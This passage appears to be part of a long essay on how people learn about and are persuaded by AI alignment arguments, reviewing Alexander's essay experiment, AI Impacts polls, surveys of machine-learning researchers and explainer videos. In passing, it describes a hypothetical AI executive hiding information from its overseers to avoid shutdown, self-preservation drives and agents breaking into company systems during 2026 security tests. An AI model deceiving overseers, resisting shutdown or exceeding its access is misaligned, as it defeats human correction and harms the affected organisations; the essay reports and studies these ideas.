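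The essays emphasized different steps, yet none was clearly better at changing people's minds about any particular step. Alexander suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers. A commenter called Salem argued that logic had played no part, since reading any essay on AI risk would bring the danger to mind. Either explanation would discourage a teacher, who would want an argument about hostile goals, for example, to change answers about hostile goals. But the essays also covered much of the same material, and the data were too noisy to reveal small differences between them.

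The questions and the scale are also ambiguous. The fourth step could get a 9 both from someone who pictures Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the Terminator films, and from someone who expects a system to pursue a badly specified goal without ill will. A 1 could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. A commenter who checked some of the questions found that 15% to 20% of people had chosen one of the two end points.

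Another commenter found four people who gave the top rating to the likelihood of human-level AI by 2100, of its hostility and of its victory, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. These answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the question about hostility assumed that nobody made any particular effort to prevent it, and these people may have expected someone to do so.

### Who took part, and what they could guess

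Only about 2% of participants had never heard of the debate about AI risk. With roughly 70 such people, or about 15 per essay, the experiment provides almost no evidence about complete newcomers. About 60% rated their familiarity as at least pretty good. A later AI Impacts poll tested short arguments instead of essays.

The remaining 38% had only a little familiarity, and their concern rose by 0.8 points. Alexander judged that this wasn't very different from the overall rise of 0.5, given the smaller sample. However, the group had about 1,000 people, and if both averages cover the same participants, everyone else's concern rose by only about 0.3. Alexander reports no test of this difference, though it may well be real. It could mean that the essays work better on people who know less, but those people also tended to consider the subject less important to begin with, so they had more room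 to move up.

The participants were also readers of Alexander's blog, and he described them as "heavily selected for liking my writing". Some may have wanted to help, and one commenter asked whether the result would hold if someone "less beloved" ran the study.

It is also unclear how much participants read. About 70% said they had finished their essay, and another 22% said they had read at least half. Alexander was skeptical, since this would mean that many people had read 20,000 words in ten minutes. The control essay was much easier to finish, at only 733 words by one reader's count. If everyone in the control group reported finishing, a little over 60% of the people given an AI essay did.

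Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 2,347 took the second. A commenter wondered whether the people who left had disliked the subject, which would make the essays look more persuasive than they were. Alexander replied that the initial rise had happened within the first survey, so later dropouts couldn't explain it. He was right about the initial rise, but dropouts could still explain some of its persistence if unconvinced readers were less likely to return. Coppock and colleagues lost a similar share of people over a month, but they checked and found no sign that the op-eds had affected who came back.

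Demand effects are a more serious problem, because anyone given an essay on the dangers of AI could guess which way their answers were supposed to move. Alexander replied that readers of the control essay kept asking what it had to do with AI risk, so they evidently hadn't all recognized it as a control. He also noted that half the sample had skipped the first set of questions by design, so that they would have no earlier number to raise, and their answers followed the same pattern as everyone else's.

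The second reply deals with people who deliberately add a point to their previous answer. The commenter who had raised the problem pointed out that it doesn't deal with politeness, since people can be more willing to agree with a claim when someone is trying to convince them of it, whether or not they gave a number earlier. Another reader, sconn, admitted feeling obliged to raise the scores to avoid seeming "unacceptably unswayed by argument". Alexander hoped to ask again after a year, when people might have forgotten which essay they had read.

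The effect lasted a month, which is some evidence against demand effects. By then sconn, for one, no longer remembered the original answers. Coppock and colleagues interpret their own lasting results the same way, but they had a stronger case because their survey covered several policy issues, and each op-ed moved opinions on its own subject while hardly affecting the others. Alexander asked only about AI risk, so his experiment couldn't make that comparison.

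### Rebutting a belief the reader doesn't hold

When a commenter called Cantor's essay terribly written, Cantor asked what was wrong with it. Rebecca Friedman, a reader who had given up partway through, gave the most useful answer. The essay uses a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. Cantor then supposes that the reader expects such an intelligent machine to realize that paperclips are a stupid goal, and asks, "But why do you think that?"

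Friedman's immediate reaction was "I'm not five years old; of course I don't think that," and Friedman stopped reading there. Friedman had grown up on science fiction and already took for granted that an alien mind needn't think like a human one. The essay seemed to be written for readers who knew nothing about its subject, and Friedman found this patronizing, while recognizing that Cantor hadn't meant it as an insult.

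Cantor said the passage was meant to answer the most common objection. Cantor sees the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, including a silly one, as the main obstacle to persuading people, and had assumed that the vast majority of readers would reject it. After hearing from Friedman, Cantor conceded that telling readers what they think may have put some of them off, and called it a habit "worth breaking".

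Cantor was right that some readers hold this view. In the comments on Alexander's original invitation, a reader called PGD found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if it wanted to turn the universe into paperclips. Another, hnau, expected any AI with human-level intelligence to reject the goals its makers gave it and choose its own. Both disputed a premise, so the passage that offended Friedman raised the question they needed to consider.

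It is hard to say how much harm the passage did overall. Friedman also disliked the essay's academic style and its appeals to the opinions of important people, and by PedroS's count only 4.5% of Cantor's readers became less concerned, the same share as for Alexander's essay. But a rating of concern wouldn't measure the main problem for teaching, which is that someone who stops at the first rebuttal learns nothing from the remaining arguments.

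A small rewording, such as "Some people expect an intelligent machine to see that paperclips are pointless", would probably help because it doesn't attribute the objection to the reader. Refutation texts often open with "many people think", which has the same advantage. Another option is to let readers choose which objections to read about. Cohen did this by putting the answers on separate web pages, which Alexander's version left out. Few people used them. After the results came out, Cohen counted 349 visitors to the site's home page, of whom at most 14 opened the page on why an intelligent AI wouldn't become moral.

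### No test of what readers understood

None of the questions tested understanding, so even a three-point rise in concern could have come from a vivid picture of a hostile robot.

The comments show that at least one reader still misunderstood the argument after reading an essay. Deiseach, who wrote at length about the essay, thought the worry was that an AI would develop a will of its own and decide to disobey. Given that understanding, Deiseach reasonably asked why people weren't discussing consciousness and why they couldn't just tell a paperclip machine to stop.

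Another commenter, Raemon, replied that the argument involves no such decision, since a system would resist being turned off simply to make more paperclips. Raemon added that if the argument came across as a story about rebellion, the people making it had failed to communicate. Deiseach also had other reasons for being unconvinced, so a low rating of concern would have looked like ordinary disagreement.

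The experiment may equally have missed a lot of learning, as Ranney and Clark's studies of global warming would have if they had measured only belief. Because the experiment didn't measure knowledge, we can't tell how much understanding lay behind Alexander's half-point.

Alexander warned that the differences between the essays could be noise, but concluded that people might as well send newcomers the Wait But Why piece. Several readers had complained about its graphs, including one that drew an exponential curve on a scale that was already logarithmic, which implies far faster growth than the text describes. This error may not matter much for raising concern, since the essay did about as well as the others. But a teacher who wanted newcomers to repeat the argument accurately would have to correct the graph first.

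## Short arguments shown with and without counterarguments

Alexander's essays ran to thousands of words, and nearly all of their readers already knew about the debate. In 2024, Katja Grace of the research organization AI Impacts and Nathan Young tried much shorter arguments on about 570 Americans recruited online. They wanted to know whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince the public. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace calls the project "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

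Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, would be to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven short arguments, including one control, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the risk again. Grace and Young relied on participants' own reports of whether they understood, so their polls measured belief, as Alexander's experiment did.

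### Counterarguments reversed the result

The polls ran in four rounds. In the first, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument and were confused to find that people mostly lowered their p(doom), often while calling the argument fairly compelling. When they removed the counterarguments, p(doom) rose slightly overall.

| | Raised p(doom) | Lowered it | Gave the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
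| With counterarguments (40 people) | 7 (18%) | 21 (53%) | 12 (30%) |
| Without them, main round (500 people) | 20% | 15% | 65% |

About the same share of people raised their p(doom) in both formats, but a larger share lowered it when they also saw counterarguments. The counterarguments seem to have mainly lowered the estimates of people who would otherwise have kept their first answer.

Forty people is a small sample, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the 28 people who changed their answers had each tossed a coin, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would come up only about 1% of the time. The rise in the main round, which averaged about 1.3 percentage points without the control argument, is less certain. In a group of 500, coin tosses would produce a gap as large as 20% to 15%, or about 100 people to 75, about 7% of the time. Grace and Young also tested the two formats in different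 rounds and didn't assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Some participants typed their p(doom) into a text box, some used a slider, and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace attributes this to people struggling to hit their first number again when they don't remember it. Someone who leaves the slider at 31% and later at 34% may not have changed their mind.

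Buttons should hide changes within a range, because a person who goes from 6% to 24% clicks the 5–25% button both times. Yet people switched buttons about as often as they changed a typed answer, which surprised Grace. Buttons can also exaggerate a change. To calculate averages, AI Impacts treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, about 2% for the 1–5% button and 11% for the 5–25% button. A person who wavers between 4% and 6% could therefore count as a rise of nine points, and a few such people matter when the average rise is 1.3 points.

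The buttons also substantially lowered people's first answers, which they gave before reading any argument. Young suggested that seeing buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low numbers feel more acceptable. Across all formats, the mean first answer was 24% and the median 11%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect of this kind. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in ___". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered people's answers, and a percentage scale may raise them.

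Most people have probably never had a reason to estimate this risk, so they may be making up a number on the spot. That makes p(doom) a poor measure of a short lesson's effect.

### An argument about music

Like the others, the control argument began with a line introducing it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the rest was only about how AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Average ratings all fell between 2 and 3, so the best and worst arguments differed little.

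Grace took this as evidence against the public's ability to tell a real argument from an irrelevant one, but the question was ambiguous. The control text makes a good case that AI will produce music, so someone could rate it a 4 without thinking that music threatens humanity. It also ranked third from last at raising p(doom), about where an irrelevant argument should rank.

People may also have read the arguments quickly. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), a review of persuasion research, notes that good arguments tend to persuade people more than bad ones, especially when people think hard about the message, for instance because it affects them personally. Online participants with no stake in the subject have little reason to think hard. One of them rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%, commenting mostly that people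 expect the technology to turn out well.

The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about familiar human problems becoming uncontrollable. One of these, called "human non-alignment" in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, is that people who get along today might want very different futures if AI gave them enormous power. A utilitarian might replace the world with machines that produce pleasure, while a deep ecologist might return it to nature. Arguments about AI systems with their own goals came next, and the argument that developers don't understand the mechanisms inside AI systems was among the least effective.

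This ranking is rough because each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round. If it holds up, it is a problem for anyone teaching alignment, because the human non-alignment argument would apply even if every AI system did exactly what its users intended. A newcomer could find that argument convincing and raise their p(doom) without learning why alignment might be hard.

### The appeal to expert opinion

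The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising p(doom), which surprised Grace because people so often use it in public. According to this argument, the people best placed to judge, such as AI researchers and forecasters, often put a substantial probability (for example, 5%) on extinction or similar disempowerment.

A commenter on AI Impacts' post suggested that, because the median participant had started at 11%, the experts' 5% gave many people a reason to lower their estimates. Someone who moves from 20% to 10% after learning that experts say 5% has found the experts persuasive, so the argument may have succeeded even though the poll would count it as a failure.

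Whether the argument should persuade people is a separate question. AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 AI researchers is a common source for such figures, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought its results were biased toward alarm. AI Impacts has received some of its funding from groups that promote effective altruism, a philosophical movement known for worrying about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that it randomly assigned questions to respondents, nearly all of whom answered one that mentioned extinction. This addresses one possible bias, but worried researchers may still have been more likely to take part.

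Survey results also depend on what researchers are asked. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that, on the whole, they weren't worried about an existential threat. Both surveys could be right, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well name something else when asked about their worries.

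A deeper objection is that nobody knows how to estimate this probability. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI would be so unprecedented that we can't estimate its odds from past events. AI Impacts' list includes the milder objection that most of these experts have no demonstrated skill at forecasting.

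The appeal is also weak as a teaching tool, because a newcomer who accepts it learns that some experts are worried but not why. It can still give a dismissive newcomer a reason to keep listening.

### Answering an objection and only mentioning it

Psychologists have compared one-sided and two-sided messages for decades, and the results depend on whether the two-sided message answers the objections it raises. A refutational message answers them, while a nonrefutational one only mentions them. In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, the communication researcher Mike Allen and colleagues compared both kinds with one-sided versions across 17 messages. The refutational versions were the most persuasive, followed by the one-sided and then the nonrefutational versions. An earlier meta-analysis that Allen worked on had found the same order.

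In Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, summarized in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones across 42 studies, with a correlation of 0.08. If half of all readers end up agreeing, that means about 54% agree after a refutational message and 46% after a one-sided one. Across 65 studies, nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of -0.05, or about five percentage points less agreement on the same assumption.

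AI Impacts used the nonrefutational format. Its published list presents each argument in a few numbered steps, followed by "selected counterarguments" with no replies. One argument is that AI will have large impacts and that large impacts bring large risks. A counterargument, made jokingly, is that by this reasoning perhaps nobody should ever leave the house. The counterarguments take up about four times as many words as the argument itself, so a reader who stops there has mostly read objections to it.

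The research therefore predicts the direction of the AI Impacts result but not its size. A five-point disadvantage is much smaller than the gap between 15% and 53% of people lowering their p(doom). The small sample and the length of the counterarguments may explain some of the difference. The subject may also matter, since people with no settled view of it are probably easier to persuade.

More recent work also makes it harder to predict the effect of a particular message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed the same 107 studies together, with 20,111 participants, and found an average difference of almost zero between two-sided and one-sided messages. This would be expected if the benefit of answering objections and the harm of leaving them unanswered roughly cancel out. But their 95% prediction interval for a new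 study ran from -0.28 to 0.27, so in a single case either format could outperform the other by far more than the averages suggest. Knowing more about the message or the audience seldom helped. O'Keefe and Hoeken had enough studies to check this for 15 of the 30 design choices they reviewed, and 97% of the resulting intervals still included both positive and negative values after accounting for one such condition.

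### Which version is honest?

The main round suggests that teachers may raise concern slightly by leaving out the objections. But newcomers taught this way can't name the main objections, which are part of understanding the argument. They may also feel misled when they first encounter an objection elsewhere.

When an argument is shown with objections but no replies, readers may assume that its proponents have no answer. If they do have a good one, the format makes the argument seem weaker than it is. A skeptic might still defend the format, which looks fairer than leaving objections out, on the grounds that readers should weigh both sides for themselves. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* also criticizes it, holding that arguers have a duty to defend their views and that mentioning an objection without answering it looks like a way to avoid that duty, though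 perhaps not as bad as ignoring the objection.

The commenter who explained the result for expert opinion found it "embarrassing (as a human)" that counterarguments could reverse the effect so dramatically, but it needn't be embarrassing. Someone who had assumed that worried experts had a very strong case could reasonably lower their p(doom) after seeing a few short steps with plausible objections. They were right to lower it only if the objections are sound, which can't be judged from p(doom) itself.

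*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* argues that answering objections is both honest and responsible and, on average, more persuasive. This is encouraging, but it doesn't address who chooses the objections. An author can look thorough by refuting only weak ones. Having the last word also makes it easy to present an open disagreement as settled.

### Argument, objection and reply

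The same commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response. This might simply reverse the effect again, but the commenter hoped that it would cancel out the effect of merely seeing a counterargument and give people a fuller understanding of the argument. Grace and Young didn't test this format. Here is an invented example, based on an argument and an objection from AI Impacts' list:

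One short argument is that humans dominate other animals mainly because we are better at thinking and coordinating, and that AI systems may become better than us at both and could then come to dominate us. One objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them. The reply is that elephants can't build on one another's inventions or organize in their millions, and the argument is about abilities like these. The objection does show that being smarter isn't enough. The argument works only if AI systems can also coordinate and act in the world, and people disagree about whether they will.

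The reply concedes part of the objection, which a message designed only to persuade might not do. It also identifies the next premise for readers to examine.

A fair test would randomly assign newcomers to read the argument alone, the argument with an objection, the argument with an objection and a reply, or the text about music. Afterward, they would state one premise and one objection in their own words, and everyone would give their p(doom) in the same kind of answer box. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who can state both a premise and an objection would take about 290 people per group. The total of about 1,160 is more than twice the number of people in all four AI Impacts polls combined. To keep the author from picking an easy objection, the researchers could ask an informed skeptic to choose it and check that the reply answers it.

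## Machine-learning researchers who doubt the arguments

The AI Impacts polls tested members of the public, many of whom had probably never thought about how AI systems learn. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI that trains systems on data, know a great deal about how these systems learn, and many still doubt the alignment arguments. A good explanation might help if they have never encountered the arguments properly, but another introduction would mostly waste their time if they understand the arguments and reject a premise. Three linked studies bear on why these researchers are doubtful, though none tested understanding.

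### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and chose the other five on recommendation. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so it was less likely to attract people who already had strong views on it. But few people replied, and those who did were probably friendlier than average.

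Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The shutdown argument, a version of instrumental convergence, was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive that notices its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves some information out of the one-page memo it sends its overseers.

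*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that the researchers were split on both the alignment argument and the shutdown argument. Common objections to the alignment argument were that developers will solve such problems in their normal work, that humans have alignment problems too, that testing will catch faults before release, that nobody will design an objective that causes such trouble, and that alignment needn't be perfect. The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers will choose a better objective and that humans or other AI systems will provide oversight. Seventeen researchers considered misuse a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

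Most of these objections dispute a premise. For example, someone who expects testing to catch the faults accepts that there will be faults. The claim that nobody will design a bad objective is harder to classify. It could be a forecast about designers, or the person making it may not realize that a system can learn an unintended goal from a sensible objective. The objection that alignment needn't be perfect responds to the word "exactly" in Gates's question, and Thorstad makes a similar point with the example of a system that cares slightly too much about green tea.

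Some researchers also wavered. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. On the shutdown argument, at least 15 of 91 did both. Thirty people said at some point that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined here as AI able to do every current human job, would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. One person categorized most of these answers, and Gates didn't check all of that work, so the counts are approximate.

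Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, 58 people answered a question about whether they had changed their minds, and 24 said they had, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to say yes.

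There was no control group, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Among those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, which means about 60% of the others did. Perhaps the unconvinced researchers had more to think about afterward. The conversation may have helped them sharpen their objections, which would count as successful teaching, but answers to the follow-up question don't separate this from persuasion.

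### Which introductions researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns then ran a small pilot study, described in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* About 28 randomly selected researchers with papers at machine-learning conferences read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table combines the three ratings.

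| Overall rank | Introduction | Place in the reading order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (introduction and first three posts) | After Russell and Bowman |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | Second to last |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | At the start, with Russell |
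| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Last |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | At the start, with Bowman |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | After Cotra |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | After Carlsmith |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | After Steinhardt |

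Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written by and for people in their own field. Carlsmith's argument, which has the clearest list of premises, ranked last. In their written answers, participants repeatedly said that they wanted to hear from AI researchers, that they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and that they wanted evidence instead of speculation.

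The ranking is rough. Gates and Bowman nearly tied for second place, as did Schulman and Russell for fourth. Steinhardt's average rating for how much people liked the piece was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, a gap that a commenter calculated could easily be due to chance. The same people went through everything in a fixed order over about three and a half hours, so earlier pieces could have affected their opinions of later ones. They could also see the authors' names, including that of Gates, who was running the study.

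It is also unclear what a high rating means. A commenter on Gates's post about the pilot pointed out that Steinhardt's series explains AI risk only briefly, mostly in part of its last post. The series' main point, that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, is presumably less controversial. The commenter suggested that an article that wasn't about AI risk could have won. Another commenter thought the unpopular pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith might be the two that discussed existential risk most directly.

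Someone who understood all six of Carlsmith's premises but rejected two might well rate their agreement with the talk a 3 and with Steinhardt's series a 6. The pilot therefore helps teachers choose something machine-learning researchers will be willing to read, but a teacher who started with Steinhardt would still have to explain the alignment arguments afterward.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), built on Gates's interviews. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of the interviews and turned the top nine into statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most of the people Field emailed were NeurIPS authors, and about 10% of those contacted responded. In the survey, AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the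 best human scientists. The table shows six of the nine statements.

| Statement | All who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
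| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that people who expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off, and to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. The "AI as an uncontrollable agent" perspective combines the belief that self-preservation drives will emerge with concern about catastrophe and greater familiarity with safety research. These perspectives resemble the tool and person categories that can make misconceptions hard to correct, although an expert may have good reasons for choosing either.

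Field describes these perspectives as two distinct worldviews, but correlations like these would also appear if experts were spread evenly between two extremes. The percentages in the table suggest considerable overlap. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently believe that a risk deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

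Halfway through the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, taken from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI, was the control. Participants then rated the same statements again. Concern rose slightly, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect.

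Field takes this as support for the idea that experts hold robust worldviews. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per group. With groups that small, comparing final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Measuring the change in each person's answers would be more sensitive, but the half-point rise in Alexander's experiment equals only about 0.2 points on Field's scale. The readings could therefore have worked as well as Alexander's essays without Field detecting it.

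### Have they heard of instrumental convergence?

Field also asked how well people knew various concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". For instrumental convergence, 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the concept. That can't be right, because the 16% who knew a little had also heard of it, as had some of the 63%.

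Researchers who don't know the term "instrumental convergence" may still know the idea. About half the sample agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many were also unfamiliar with technical terms from machine learning itself, though they may use the ideas every day. For example, 43% had never heard of, or had only heard of, empirical risk minimization, a basic principle in the theory of how systems learn from data.

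### Ignorance or disagreement?

Field suggests that skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with its premises. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If all 111 people answered, about 26 knew the concept, and only about four of them agreed. Safety researchers may account for part of the gap. They made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and their average of 1.29 suggests that hardly any of them agreed. If all ten knew the concept and none agreed,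 removing them would leave four out of 16, or 25%. The remaining gap between 25% and 41% could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has a reason both to reject the conclusion and to skip the literature. Gates's interviews give this some support. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) found that believing AGI will happen was almost a prerequisite for concern, while having heard of AI safety or alignment only weakly predicted sympathy for the arguments.

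The interviews are also a better test than Field's survey, because Gates explained the arguments to everyone. About 57 of the researchers hadn't heard of AI alignment before, and 30 of them, roughly half, called the alignment argument valid at some point. Of the 39 or so who had heard of it, about 25 did, and more than a third never did. Politeness toward the interviewer may have raised the number who agreed in both groups. Even so, it is hard to attribute the second group's skepticism to lack of exposure.

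A commenter on the Gates and Burns pilot had a similar impression from a quick look at the written answers. Many of the researchers seemed familiar with basic safety arguments but didn't accept them, for reasons they hadn't fully spelled out. The commenter thought it risky to assume that the arguments were correct and only needed better framing. Some written answers in Field's survey are informed objections of this kind. One person evidently understood what a reading inferred from a graph but thought the extrapolation was naive, and pointed out that the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually predict impossibly small transistors.

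Some evidence also suggests that ignorance of the arguments may play a part. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates notes that randomly chosen researchers generally gave less carefully thought-through arguments than the five experts selected individually. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests another explanation, that many people in the field aren't confident AI will go well but assume it will by default, and see no need to change anything until the evidence to the contrary is overwhelming. Someone with this view could state every premise correctly and still disagree about who has the burden of proof.

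Experts' skepticism probably has several causes, and unfamiliarity probably explains less of it than Field suggests. Attributing it mainly to ignorance would repeat the mistake of the deficit model, which explains the public's skepticism the same way.

Most of Gates's participants agreed to share anonymized transcripts, so two raters could judge, without any new interviews, whether each person restated the argument correctly before objecting to it. The Forecasting Research Institute instead had worried experts and skeptical forecasters discuss their differences at length.

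### Have the objections changed?

All three studies are now historical evidence. Gates conducted the interviews before ChatGPT existed, and the most common reason researchers gave for saying AGI would never happen was that they couldn't see the progress of the time leading to it. Later progress has weakened this objection about feasibility the most. As late as November 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave AI only a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

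*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed results from the University College London survey, which 4,260 researchers answered in June and July 2024. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Asked what one thing worried them most, 3.4% gave answers about existential risk, 4.0% about alignment and control, and 10.6% about malicious use. One respondent expressed a simple version of the tool view: "Nothing, it's just a software." The survey didn't ask about the premises of the alignment arguments. But those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%), which again suggests that much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do.

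In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The participants worried most often about concentrated power and about progress speeding up in secret, neither of which requires a misaligned system. They were an unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruited some for their published work on self-improving AI and found others through an AI safety training program.

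All of this fieldwork took place before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic, Google and Meta have acknowledged. In a survey reported since then, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This suggests that concern is now widespread, but a researcher could support a slowdown because of job losses or misuse and still reject the alignment arguments.

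No published survey appears to have repeated Gates's or Field's questions since the incidents, so it is unknown whether researchers still raise the same objections. One objection was that testing will catch faults before they cause harm, but in these incidents the tests themselves caused the harm. A skeptic could reply that people discovered what the agents had done and were still able to stop them.

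## Explainer videos

A video can reach millions of people, far more than one-on-one interviews can. By December 2025, one video about how AI might cause human extinction had about 8.9 million views and had cost roughly two cents per view to make. YouTube's data for video makers includes how long viewers watched, but not what they understood.

### Three channels

Robert Miles has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, many of them for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. In *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety*, he starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of reasons people give for not worrying and answers them one by one. Because the reasons are other people's, viewers aren't told that they believe something silly, which is what put Rebecca Friedman off Cantor's essay. But the list mixes likely misreadings, such as "we can just turn it off", with forecasts,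 such as "it's too soon to worry".

Rational Animations' animated film *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* adapts an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest advocates of the alignment arguments. In the story, a machine grants wishes by changing which events happen. Its owner, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, wishes for her to get as far as possible from the building's center. The building explodes and throws her body clear. The story is a counterexample to the belief that a goal is safe if it sounds right. The obvious objection is that the owner should have added a condition, but that only leads to further ways for the wish to go wrong. The film is memorable, but it illustrates a badly stated goal and doesn't explain how a system could learn an unintended goal in training. A skeptic could also give Thorstad's reply that language models already grasp ordinary moral limits.

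AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. Its first long video, Aric Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025), retells *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the transcript in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, Floyd opens with the scenario's claim that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution did. He then vouches for Kokotajlo's record and says the scenario ends in human extinction unless people make different choices.

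The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through several generations of AI. When it reaches Agent 4, which does most of the company's research, Floyd disputes the idea that only a conscious machine could want anything. He says he doesn't think the Volkswagen Group is alive, but he does think it wants less regulation. This gives newcomers an alternative to picturing AI as a tool or a person, though a company is an imperfect example because it is made up of people with their own motives.

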